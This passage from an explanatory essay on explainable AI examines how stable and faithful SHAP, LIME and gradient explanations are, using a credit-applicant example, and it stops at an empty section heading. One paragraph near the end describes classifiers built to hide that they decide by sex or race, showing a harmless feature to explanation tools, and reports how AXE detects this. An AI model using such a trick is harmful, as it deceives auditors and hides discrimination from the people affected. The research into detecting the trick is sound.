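Hwang and colleagues counted a change only if it exceeded a reference, the average change in the top three features when a ranking is slightly shuffled at random. They measured the distance between two lists as 1 minus the fraction of all features named in either list that appear in both. If one of the three features is replaced, the lists share two of four features, so the distance is 0.5. The reference was always below 0.5 (0.298 for German Credit), so replacing even one feature counted as a change. The 49% is therefore the share of comparisons in which the two lists differed by at least one feature. Two completely random rankings of ten features would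 have different features in their top three more than 99% of the time.

The leading feature also changed between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it differed in 42.9% of run pairs, and for 67.7% of the borrowers at least one of the five runs put a different feature first. But it differed in only 4.4% of run pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, so the worst figures describe one dataset and one type of model. Alice is also an extreme case. Her top three changed in all ten pairs, whereas the median applicant in German Credit had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

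Explanations seem to be less stable when there are many features. In a further test on heart patients with 278 features each, the top three features differed in about 80% of run pairs. With SHAP set to report ten features per patient, two runs typically shared about half of them.

### Why the measure decides the verdict

A common way to compare two explanations is the Euclidean distance between their attributions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. By this measure, the share of run pairs that exceeded the reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. An invented example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose an applicant has ten features, and two runs give these attributions, with the other four at zero:

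| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

The distance between the runs is 0.008, well below the reference of about 0.125 that Hwang and colleagues' formula gives for ten features. Yet the top three features are A, B and C in the first run and F, E and D in the second.

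Both measures are accurate. The small distance matters to an analyst who wants to know how much each feature contributed, since no attribution moved by more than 0.005. An applicant who receives only the names of three features gets a completely different list. Much of the problem comes from ranking six nearly equal features, because the ranking implies differences that the numbers don't support.

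Near-ties may also explain why confident predictions didn't always have stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but for several models trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they were at least as unstable for the confident ones. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset fell seriously behind on their payments. If the average prediction is close to that figure, a borrower with a predicted risk of 2% is less than five percentage points below the average. SHAP then divides those few points among ten features, so the features' scores are often close.

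### Stable but far from the full data

Replacing the background rows with K-means cluster centres made SHAP much more stable. But when Hwang and colleagues compared the K-means explanations for Give Me Some Credit with explanations based on all the training data, the top three features differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with K-means and only 6% with randomly drawn rows.

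The running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² at (3, 1), shows how this can happen. Suppose the full background has three rows: (3, −1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). Their predictions are 3, 0 and 3, with an average of 2. SHAP attributes the whole difference from that average, 3 − 2 = 1, to x2, because x1 is the same in every background row. If we replace the three rows with their centre, (3, 0), the baseline prediction drops to 0 and x2 gets 3. The centre never changes, so x2 gets 3 on every run. Repeating the calculation can't recover the information that x2 varies in both directions, because the centre doesn't contain it.

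### More samples and intervals

Drawing more background rows reduces the sampling error without changing what SHAP estimates. On Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. Using all the training rows reduced the measured disagreement almost to zero on Diabetes, but it remained at about 9–13% for the neural networks on German Credit, where SHAP still evaluated only a small fraction of the feature sets.

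Computing time is a weaker excuse for a single applicant than for a whole dataset. One configuration took 24 hours for 9,000 borrowers, or about ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per applicant, and a bank could spend that long on each disputed refusal.

Another remedy is to report the variation. Hwang and colleagues suggest running the method several times and showing the range of each attribution and rank. For Alice, whose predicted probability of being a bad risk was 94%, their five runs gave:

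| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

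None of the ranges includes zero, so each of the six effects has the same direction in every run. Their ranking changes between runs, so the calculation doesn't support a notice that presents any of these features as the main reason.

Averaging the five runs would give a better estimate than any one of them. If SHAP tries every set of features, the average equals the result of a single run with all 500 background rows. Keeping the runs separate shows their spread, though the range of five runs is only a rough guide to how far a sixth might fall outside it.

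Hwang and colleagues mention an earlier Bayesian framework that provides more formal intervals, but note that its evaluation didn't address disagreement about ranks. Tang and colleagues reduce each explanation to a single number. They keep only the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and add up the squared gaps between the resulting predictions and the original one. They then rerun the method to get a 95% interval for that number. In tests with LIME and SHAP on three datasets, the intervals were wider on average when the researchers made the sampling cruder. A wide interval can indicate that an explanation is unstable, but it doesn't show which feature's attribution is uncertain.

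Any interval based on reruns covers only the variation between runs. With K-means, Alice's intervals would probably be narrow, but they could all be centred on the wrong numbers for comparing her with the full training data.

### Changing the input slightly

Suppose Alice had £10 more in savings. Most people would expect nearly the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a measure. Let E(x) be the list of attributions for an input x. Then

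L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The measure gives the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. It is a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, and a higher value means a less stable explanation.

In the running example, moving the input from (3, 1) to (3, 1.01) changes the gradient from (1, 6) to (1.02, 6.06). That is a distance of 0.063, or 6.3 times the 0.01 change in the input. The largest ratio in any direction is 6.6. For SHAP with baseline (0, 0), both attributions equal half the output, and the largest ratio is 4.3.

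SHAP's two attributions stay exactly equal to each other however the input changes, so all the measured instability comes from the change in the prediction. Attributions that add up to the prediction have to change when it does. The measure also depends on units, which makes it hard to compare slopes with contributions.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, replaced the absolute changes with percentages. Their *relative input stability* divides the percentage change in the attributions by the percentage change in the features. For very small changes in the running example, this reverses the order of the methods:

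| Explanation at (3, 1) | Absolute measure | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The gradient is the least stable by the first measure and the most stable by the second. But a percentage change is undefined for a feature or an attribution that starts at zero, such as the number of missed payments for an applicant who has none.

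Two other versions divide the same percentage change in the attributions by a different quantity. *Relative representation stability* uses the change in a network's internal values, and *relative output stability* uses the change in its output score. These versions exist because a model can reach the same decision on two nearly identical inputs through different internal computations. The explanations should then differ, and dividing by a large internal change prevents the measure from penalising that difference. However, two networks with the same output for every input can have different internal values, so relative representation stability could give the same explanation method a different score on each.

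### What the experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each test input for the point whose explanation differed most. LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. On images of handwritten digits, a little random noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities, but the explanations from LIME and from occlusion sometimes changed a lot. In one photograph of a dog, they found an almost invisible alteration that moved the predicted probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

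They concluded that methods that vary the input were less stable than gradient-based ones. Part of that difference may come from random variation between runs. If LIME's attributions vary by 0.02 between runs on the same input, then for two inputs 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input can be 20 even if the model treats them identically. Their tests on tabular data also used random forests, whose output jumps at every split.

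Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three methods that have no sampling noise: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale that normally has 256 levels. The network's decisions stayed the same, but for each method, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important were still in the top 1,000.

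Chance would give an overlap of about 2% in a picture of 50,000 pixels, so the maps were far from random. Comparing exact pixels is also a strict test, because importance can move to a neighbouring pixel without visibly changing the map. But when Ghorbani and colleagues chose the changes deliberately, they could move the highlighted area to a completely different part of the picture. In one picture, the network still recognised a trailer truck while the map highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

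They explain the effect by the model's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the input changes. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by approximately H·δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and the gradient never changes. In an image, thousands of pixel changes, each too small to see, can shift the gradient in the same direction and add up to a large effect. Networks built from ReLUs are made of flat pieces, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where two pieces meet.

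Later studies also found instability. In 2022, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a random control on three datasets about credit, bail and income. None was completely stable, though SmoothGrad was the most stable by the measures that account for the model's behaviour. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of noise, duplicated features, model updates and gradual shifts in the data, which are ordinary disturbances rather than worst cases. They report widespread failures in popular methods.

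Sengupta and colleagues define their index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after the disturbance. An explanation that never changes, such as the vendor's list that is the same for everybody, scores a perfect 1. They accept that the index can't replace a test of faithfulness. They also report high scores for mutual information, which is unsurprising because this statistic measures how strongly a feature and the output are related over a whole dataset and doesn't explain a single prediction.

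An average can also hide differences between groups of people. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared the quality of explanations, including their stability, across groups such as men and women. Disparities were more likely for complex, non-linear models, and were most prominent in faithfulness and the number of features used, rather than in stability. A lender could easily check all three.

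### Is the method or the model to blame?

Suppose a decision tree splits first on savings, at £3,000, then on loan duration for applicants below that amount and on job for those above it. Two applicants who are identical except that one has £2,990 in savings and the other £3,010 could get the same predicted risk for different reasons. An explanation that gave both the same reasons would be wrong about at least one of them. *ExSum* (2022) uses a similar tree, with inputs of 2.99 and 3.01, to argue that stability generally conflicts with correctness.

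Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results the same way. The gradient correctly measures the network's slope at both the original picture and the altered one, so they attribute the different explanations to the network, whose slope changes so much between two nearly identical points. This reasoning works for the gradient because it is an exact calculation of a well-defined quantity, but it doesn't apply if LIME or KernelSHAP gives different explanations for the same input.

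A user can separate the two causes. Rerunning the method on the unchanged input shows how much of the variation is sampling noise. Running the model on several points between the two inputs shows whether the model's behaviour changes there. If it does, a £20 difference in savings switches the bank's model from one set of criteria to another, which is probably a fault in the model.

Whether the explanation should include such a switch depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer debugging the model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including artefacts. Someone who wants to understand the thing being modelled, such as default, needs the influences that persist across similar cases, and may reasonably want an explanation that is more stable than the model. Alice is closer to the developer, since she is owed the reasons that applied to her own application.

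### Smoothing the explanation or the model

SmoothGrad's averaging can make an explanation more stable. For ReLU(x − 10), the slope jumps at x = 10, but the average slope under Gaussian noise is the probability that x plus the noise exceeds 10, which rises smoothly with x.

| x | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.496 |
| 10.01 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.504 |

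Agarwal and colleagues, whose 2021 paper linked SmoothGrad to a simplified LIME, also proved that both methods' explanations change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where G is the model's steepest slope. In the ReLU example, this limit is 5 for σ = 0.1 and 0.5 for σ = 1. The limit doesn't grow with the number of features, which matters for images because they have many pixels.

Adding more noise widens the neighbourhood that smoothing averages over, which can make the explanation less accurate for individual points. A slope of about 0.5 describes the region around 10 fairly, but it is wrong at every point other than 10, and at 10 the slope is undefined. Smoothing also doesn't help with every function. In the running example, it adds the same amount, σ², to the slope in x1 at every input, so the explanation changes exactly as fast as the plain gradient does.

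The alternative is to use a smoother model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove lower bounds on the probability that SHAP and other methods give similar explanations for nearby inputs. The bounds depend on how likely the model's output is to change only gradually between those inputs. A smoother model seems the better remedy for a bank, because it removes the sharp changes instead of averaging them out of the explanation. But the bank would have to check that the smoother model still predicts well. The output should also still jump where a legal rule sets a strict cut-off, such as a minimum age.

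### Retraining the model

Neural networks are usually trained from random starting weights, with the data in random order, so retraining usually produces a different model, which may be just as accurate. Researchers call the existence of many different, equally accurate models *model multiplicity*, or the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error on the data is at most some tolerance ε.

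Correlated features are especially likely to trade places between these models. Two copies of the same income are the extreme case, and imperfect correlation has a milder effect that we can calculate. Suppose x1 and x2 both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The most accurate linear model is 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2. Moving a weight of δ from x1 to x2 changes each prediction by δ·(x2 − x1), which adds 2δ²(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error. If we tolerate an extra error of 0.01, the weight of x1 can fall within these ranges:

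| Correlation ρ | Largest shift δ | Possible weight of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.11 to 1.31 |

For an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1, these weights are also the SHAP attributions relative to the average. When the features are uncorrelated, x1 ranks first in every acceptable model of this kind. At a correlation of 0.75, x2 ranks first in some acceptable models, and at 0.99, x1 has a negative attribution in a few.

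In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show the same thing with neural networks. They generated 1,000 data points with four features, where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.75 and played interchangeable roles in the outcome. Five networks trained on these data had typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62, small relative to the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. For an input with all four features equal, four of the networks gave x2 the largest SHAP attribution, while the other, the second most accurate of the five, gave x1 the largest.

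Whether rerunning SHAP or retraining the model changes the explanations more depends on the dataset. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed them more on German Credit and Diabetes, which have only a few hundred training rows each, while rerunning changed them more on the two datasets with tens of thousands. For a bank with little data, using more background rows may therefore barely reduce the variation in explanations from one version of its model to the next. Those versions work differently, so faithful explanations of them should differ.

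### Averaging over models

One way to deal with this variety is to average the attributions from several models. Laberge and colleagues averaged them over their five networks and got 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1. The formula behind their data is a sum of separate terms, so we can calculate SHAP's attributions for it directly, and they are about 4.5 for both features. The averages are reasonable estimates, but their order depends on which five networks the researchers happened to train. The networks scored 0.87 out of 1 for how consistently they ranked the two features, which makes this accidental order look well supported.

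Laberge and colleagues propose to report only the comparisons on which every sufficiently accurate model (the Rashomon set) agrees. In their example, x1 and x2 both rank above x3, and x3 ranks above x4, but x1 and x2 are not ranked against each other. They prove that any comparison the method reports also holds in the averaged rankings, so the method removes doubtful claims without adding contrary ones. The results depend on the tolerance ε, because a looser tolerance admits more models, which all agree on fewer comparisons. The method covers the whole Rashomon set for some types of model, including linear models and random forests, but not for neural networks.

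For a scientist who wants to learn which features matter for default, a consensus across models is more useful than the ranking from any one of them. It doesn't answer Alice's question, because only one model refused her, and the others might have approved the loan. The bank could avoid this problem by deciding with the average of several models. SHAP's attributions for an averaged model equal the average of its members' attributions, so the averaged attributions would describe the model that made the decision. In Laberge and colleagues' example, the averaged model was also more accurate than any of the five networks, with an error of 0.42.

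## How is an explanation tested against the model?

A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model. In real applications, researchers have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They damage the model and see whether its explanations change, remove the features cited in an explanation and see whether the prediction changes, or set up a case in which they know the model's reasons in advance.

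### Scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test explanations of image classifiers. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the whole network was random. At each step they computed an attribution map for the same picture and compared it with the map from the trained network.

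| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | It changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM | It stayed the same, even with every weight random | Fail |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The outline of the object stayed, but the signs changed | Depends on the measure |

A method that fails the test can't help a developer debug a network, because it returns much the same map whatever the network has learned. The maps from guided backpropagation also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. People had found such maps convincing because they highlighted the edges of objects.

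A small example explains the mixed results. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 8, and the trained network's slopes are 0.4, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.5, 1.6). With random slopes of −0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4, it gives (0, 0, 0.3, −3.2). If we ignore signs, the ranking is the same, with the brightest pixel first and the black ones at zero, because most of the pattern comes from the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues found the same with photographs. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored signs, but when they included signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

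In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new pictures. The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the handwritten digit clearly, and an analyst could have taken them for explanations of a working classifier.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence that an explanation is reliable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the scrambling test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass the test perfectly, even though its output would explain nothing.

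The result also depends on how researchers run the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled a newer type of image network and found that rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation for the final layer. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data, so the test can't be the only basis for comparing methods. For example, on images of digits against a black background, any method that multiplies by the pixel value will highlight the digit whatever the network does, so it looks worse than it would on photographs with no black areas.

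Developers can also adjust a method until it passes the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. It proposed modified versions of LRP and gradient times input whose maps lose most of the outline. This loss shows that a map depends more on the weights, but a noisier map could also lose the outline.

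### Removing the features that an explanation names

A *deletion* test checks whether the features named in an explanation affect the prediction. It replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, then the second, and so on, recording the output each time. A better ranking makes the output fall faster. An *insertion* test starts with every feature removed and restores them in order of rank, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

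Neither test can rank the features in the running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² at (3, 1), if the neutral value is 0. Setting either input to 0 takes the output from 3 to 0, and removing the other changes nothing further. Insertion starts at 0, stays there when either feature returns, and reaches 3 only when both are back. Other neutral values do produce a winner:

| Replacements for (x1, x2) | Output without x1 | Output without x2 | Ranking that scores better |
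|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | x2 first |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | x1 first |

The test therefore needs a baseline, just as SHAP does, and a method whose baseline matches the test's has an advantage.

Removal tests are more informative when they include a random ranking for comparison. Fan and colleagues did this with hospital data, using three types of neural network on three prediction tasks, nine combinations in all. An explanation scored well if the predicted probability fell a lot when they removed the features it marked as relevant, and little when they removed the others. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP scored higher than the random ranking in all nine combinations, but LIME and DeepLIFT each scored lower than it in three. DeepLIFT's three low scores were all on networks that use attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against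 one another. LIME used only 200 variations per explanation, which may account for some of its low scores.

Rawal and colleagues object that many removal tests favour one kind of explanation. Such a test changes the input and measures how well the attributions predict the change in output. LIME and KernelSHAP choose their attributions by optimising a measure of this kind, and LIME approaches the gradient as its noise shrinks. A test that uses the same measure as one of these methods therefore favours that method by design.

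### A benchmark over 32 datasets

The most recent large comparison shows this effect clearly. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and two tree ensembles on each of 32 real datasets. They explained a few predictions per class with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion that replaces each feature with its average.

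They then graded the explanations with two faithfulness measures. The *Faithfulness Estimate* is the correlation between a feature's attribution and the change in output when that feature is altered (best score 1). *Selectivity* is a deletion test that removes features cumulatively (best score 0). The ranges below cover the averages for groups of models with similar accuracy.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
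|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation scores far higher than the other methods on the first measure. But Pereira and colleagues point out that this measure comes close to correlating feature ablation's attributions with themselves, because each attribution is the change in output when one feature is altered. The same explanations score almost identically on the second measure. LIME was the least faithful by the first measure and generally the most stable. Its low scores may come more from the researchers' choice of a very narrow neighbourhood width (0.1) than from LIME itself.

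The benchmark's main conclusion is that the quality of an explanation depends more on the dataset than on how well the model predicts. There is good evidence that accuracy matters little. KernelSHAP's average faithfulness never differed by more than 0.07 between inputs that all three models classified correctly and inputs that all three got wrong. A bank therefore can't assume that explanations of an accurate model will be accurate.

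The evidence for the dataset's role is weaker. Most measures had only a weak to moderate correlation with the number of features. The strongest correlation, 0.71, was for *complexity*, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions. Some of that correlation comes from the definition, because the highest possible complexity is the logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for a dataset with four features and 7.5 for one with 1,776. KernelSHAP also used 200 samples per explanation for every dataset, which is few for the average of 93 features, so part of the apparent effect of the data may come from using so few samples.

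### Retraining after the removal

Removing features can leave an input unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall even if those features were unimportant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network that classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. A new network trained on damaged photographs reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the original fall occurred because the damaged photographs were unlike the first network's training data.

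Their solution, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the maps were at finding informative pixels.

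A test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the informative four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

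On photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, despite needing many times the computation. A variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports poor ROAR results for Integrated Gradients, which it takes as a sign that methods that satisfy axioms such as completeness still need testing.

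Retraining is a problem because the new network isn't the one being explained, and it can learn to use whatever information is left. If a bank's data contains two copies of an applicant's income and the explanation correctly names the copy that the model uses, removing that copy doesn't lower accuracy because the new model switches to the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed. ROAR also gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether Alice's explanation is right.

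A more basic flaw is that ROAR scores depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which used the model. A retrained network still reached 62.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5.3% when they formed one random rectangle. A map with large solid patches therefore gets a better score than a speckled one, even if both are meaningless.

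They then blurred the maps from several methods. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't add any to a map. But two kinds of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and did so slightly more often in ROAD, a newer variant of the test. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had suggested that Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method because Grad-CAM's maps were smooth, and this lead disappeared when the other method's maps were smoothed too.

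Song and colleagues also construct a case in which a worse explanation gets a better score. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, and let the correct label equal x1. Suppose an explanation faithfully reports what a model relies on, which is x1 half the time and x2 the other half. If we remove the named feature, x1 survives in half the rows, and a retrained model can be right 75% of the time. If an explanation instead names x1 every time, regardless of what the model uses, removing x1 leaves no information about the label, and the retrained model can do no better than 50%. ROAR gives the second explanation a better score because it measures which features contain information about the label, and these may not be the features the model uses.

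### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid removing anything if they already know the right explanation. The simplest approach is to explain a model that people can read. OpenXAI, a standard benchmark for tabular data, uses a logistic regression and treats its coefficients as the correct explanation. Like the model recovery test, this favours slopes over contributions. Rawal and colleagues add that the usual scores compare only ranks and signs. An explanation that ranks x1 above x2 and gives both a positive sign gets full marks whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although x2 hardly matters in the first model and matters almost as much as x1 in the second.

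Researchers can also test explanations on synthetic data. XAI-Bench, which Liu, Khandagale and colleagues released in 2021, uses datasets with known distributions, so researchers can calculate conditional Shapley values accurately and compare a method's output with them. This test treats conditional Shapley values as the correct answer, although people disagree about which of two value functions to use.

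Katakam generated three tasks with 20 features each, most of them noise. In the linear task, a weighted sum of five features determined the outcome. In the interaction task, six features determined it, mostly through products such as x0·x1. In the third, a few features affected the outcome through curves and products. A neural network learned each task. The scores below are the average rank correlations between a method's attributions and those built into the task. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's method, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that suppresses directions in which the network's output rarely varies.

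| Method | Linear | Curves and products | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The scores are better than they look because a perfect score is not always possible. In the linear task, the planted answer gives all 15 noise features the value 0, so a method that gives every feature a different value can score at most 0.76. This maximum differs between tasks, so comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them across a row.

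LIME probably fell from second place to last because its linear fit misses the interaction between x0 and x1. In a wide neighbourhood, the best straight-line slope for x0 in the product x0·x1 is the average of x1, which is 0 in these data. The fit therefore shows no effect for x0, although x0 may matter a great deal for a particular row. In the interaction task, LIME put 63% of its total attribution on the 14 noise features, only slightly less than the 70% an even spread would give them.

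But the planted answer comes from the formula that generated the data, and the network may not have learned that formula. Katakam added random errors to the labels, and the networks still fitted every training row, which requires some memorising. The networks may have used noise features to memorise, and an attribution to those features would then be faithful. The benchmark leaves out misclassified rows because the network may have used the wrong features there, but it could have done so in correctly classified rows too.

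The planted answer is also the slope of the true formula times the input. In the running example that would be (3, 6), or one-third and two-thirds after rescaling, so SHAP's equal split from a baseline of (0, 0) would be scored down. This choice suits AGOP-IxG, which multiplies a modified gradient by the input. It can't explain AGOP-IxG's whole lead, though, because plain gradient times input did poorly.

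In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which one feature was unrelated to the outcome. Then, only when explaining predictions, they replaced that feature with a noisy copy of the model's own output. For images, they used a bright pixel in the corner. They report that LIME and SHAP were prone to attributing predictions to the replaced feature, which was intended to have no effect on them. If a model truly ignores a feature, that feature's exact interventional SHAP value is zero. A nonzero attribution therefore suggests that the model responded slightly to the feature, or that the method was estimating something else.

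Their score is also hard to interpret because it penalises attributions for rising and falling with the model's output, which completeness requires. Tan and colleagues proposed a correction that reduced the score by only 1.8% on average.

### Predicting the model from the named features

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to test explanations without a planted answer or unnatural inputs. It tests whether the features an explanation names are enough to predict the model's decisions on real data. Suppose an explanation of Alice's refusal names savings and loan duration. AXE finds the few applicants in the data who are closest to her on those two features, ignoring all others. If the model refused most of them too, the explanation has recovered the decision. AXE repeats this for every explained applicant and reports how often the explanation recovers the model's decision.

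In their illustration, a model approves anyone with x1 above 0 and ignores x2, and the data form four clusters centred on (±2, ±2). For a person at (2, 2), an explanation that names x1 scores close to 1 because the neighbours with similar x1 values were all approved. One that names x2 scores about 0.5 because only half of the neighbours with similar x2 values were approved. A test that adds noise to the named feature gives both explanations 0 until the noise is large enough to push x1 across the boundary. By then, many of the altered inputs fall outside the clusters.

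They also tried AXE on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models decide by sex or race alone on real people's records, but use a harmless feature on the artificial variations that LIME and SHAP generate, so LIME or SHAP reports the harmless feature. The researchers compared explanations naming the true feature with explanations naming a decoy, in ten cases about credit and crime. AXE ranked the true explanation higher in all ten. A test that adds noise to the most important feature got three cases wrong, and one that adds noise to the unimportant features got seven wrong. Those tests query the model on the same kind of artificial input as LIME and SHAP, so the deception works on them too.

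This is impressive, but the cases were easy for AXE because a single feature determined every decision. AXE can also give a high score to an explanation that names a feature the model never uses. If the model uses x1 and x2 is an unused copy of it, applicants with similar x2 also have similar x1, so an explanation naming x2 scores as well as one naming x1. In effect, AXE treats correlated features as conditional values do. Its scores may also be too high when one decision is much more common than the other. If a model approves 95% of applicants, the nearest neighbours of an approved applicant will usually be approved whichever features the explanation names.

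### Do the tests agree?

The tests give very different grades to the same method. Integrated Gradients is a good example because so many researchers have included it:

| Test | Result for Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) | Signs change, outline stays |
| ROAR, photographs (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random |
| Removal without retraining, hospital data (Fan and colleagues) | Better than random in all nine combinations |
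| Planted answers, synthetic tables (Katakam) | Behind SHAP in two tasks of three by a clear margin, and close behind in the other |
| ROAR, income data (Katakam) | First of five, by a tiny margin |

Some of this variation comes from the data and the settings. On photographs, for instance, the baseline was a black image, which prevents dark pixels from getting any credit. But tests also disagree when the data and settings are the same. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised a network's weights and tracked two common measures. Infidelity, which compares attributions with changes in output, became much worse after the second or third layer, while a measure of stability hardly changed. The two measures differed because the explanations had become less accurate without becoming less stable. The paper adds that this pattern depends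 on how the weights are randomised.

A disagreement between two tests of *faithfulness* is more troubling, as in the benchmark of 32 datasets, where one test showed wide differences between the methods and the other showed no clear difference. Rawal and colleagues also found that the two tests that add noise gave high ranks to an explanation method that produced random numbers, which leaves little reason to trust how those tests rank LIME and SHAP.

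### Do planted results carry over to real models?

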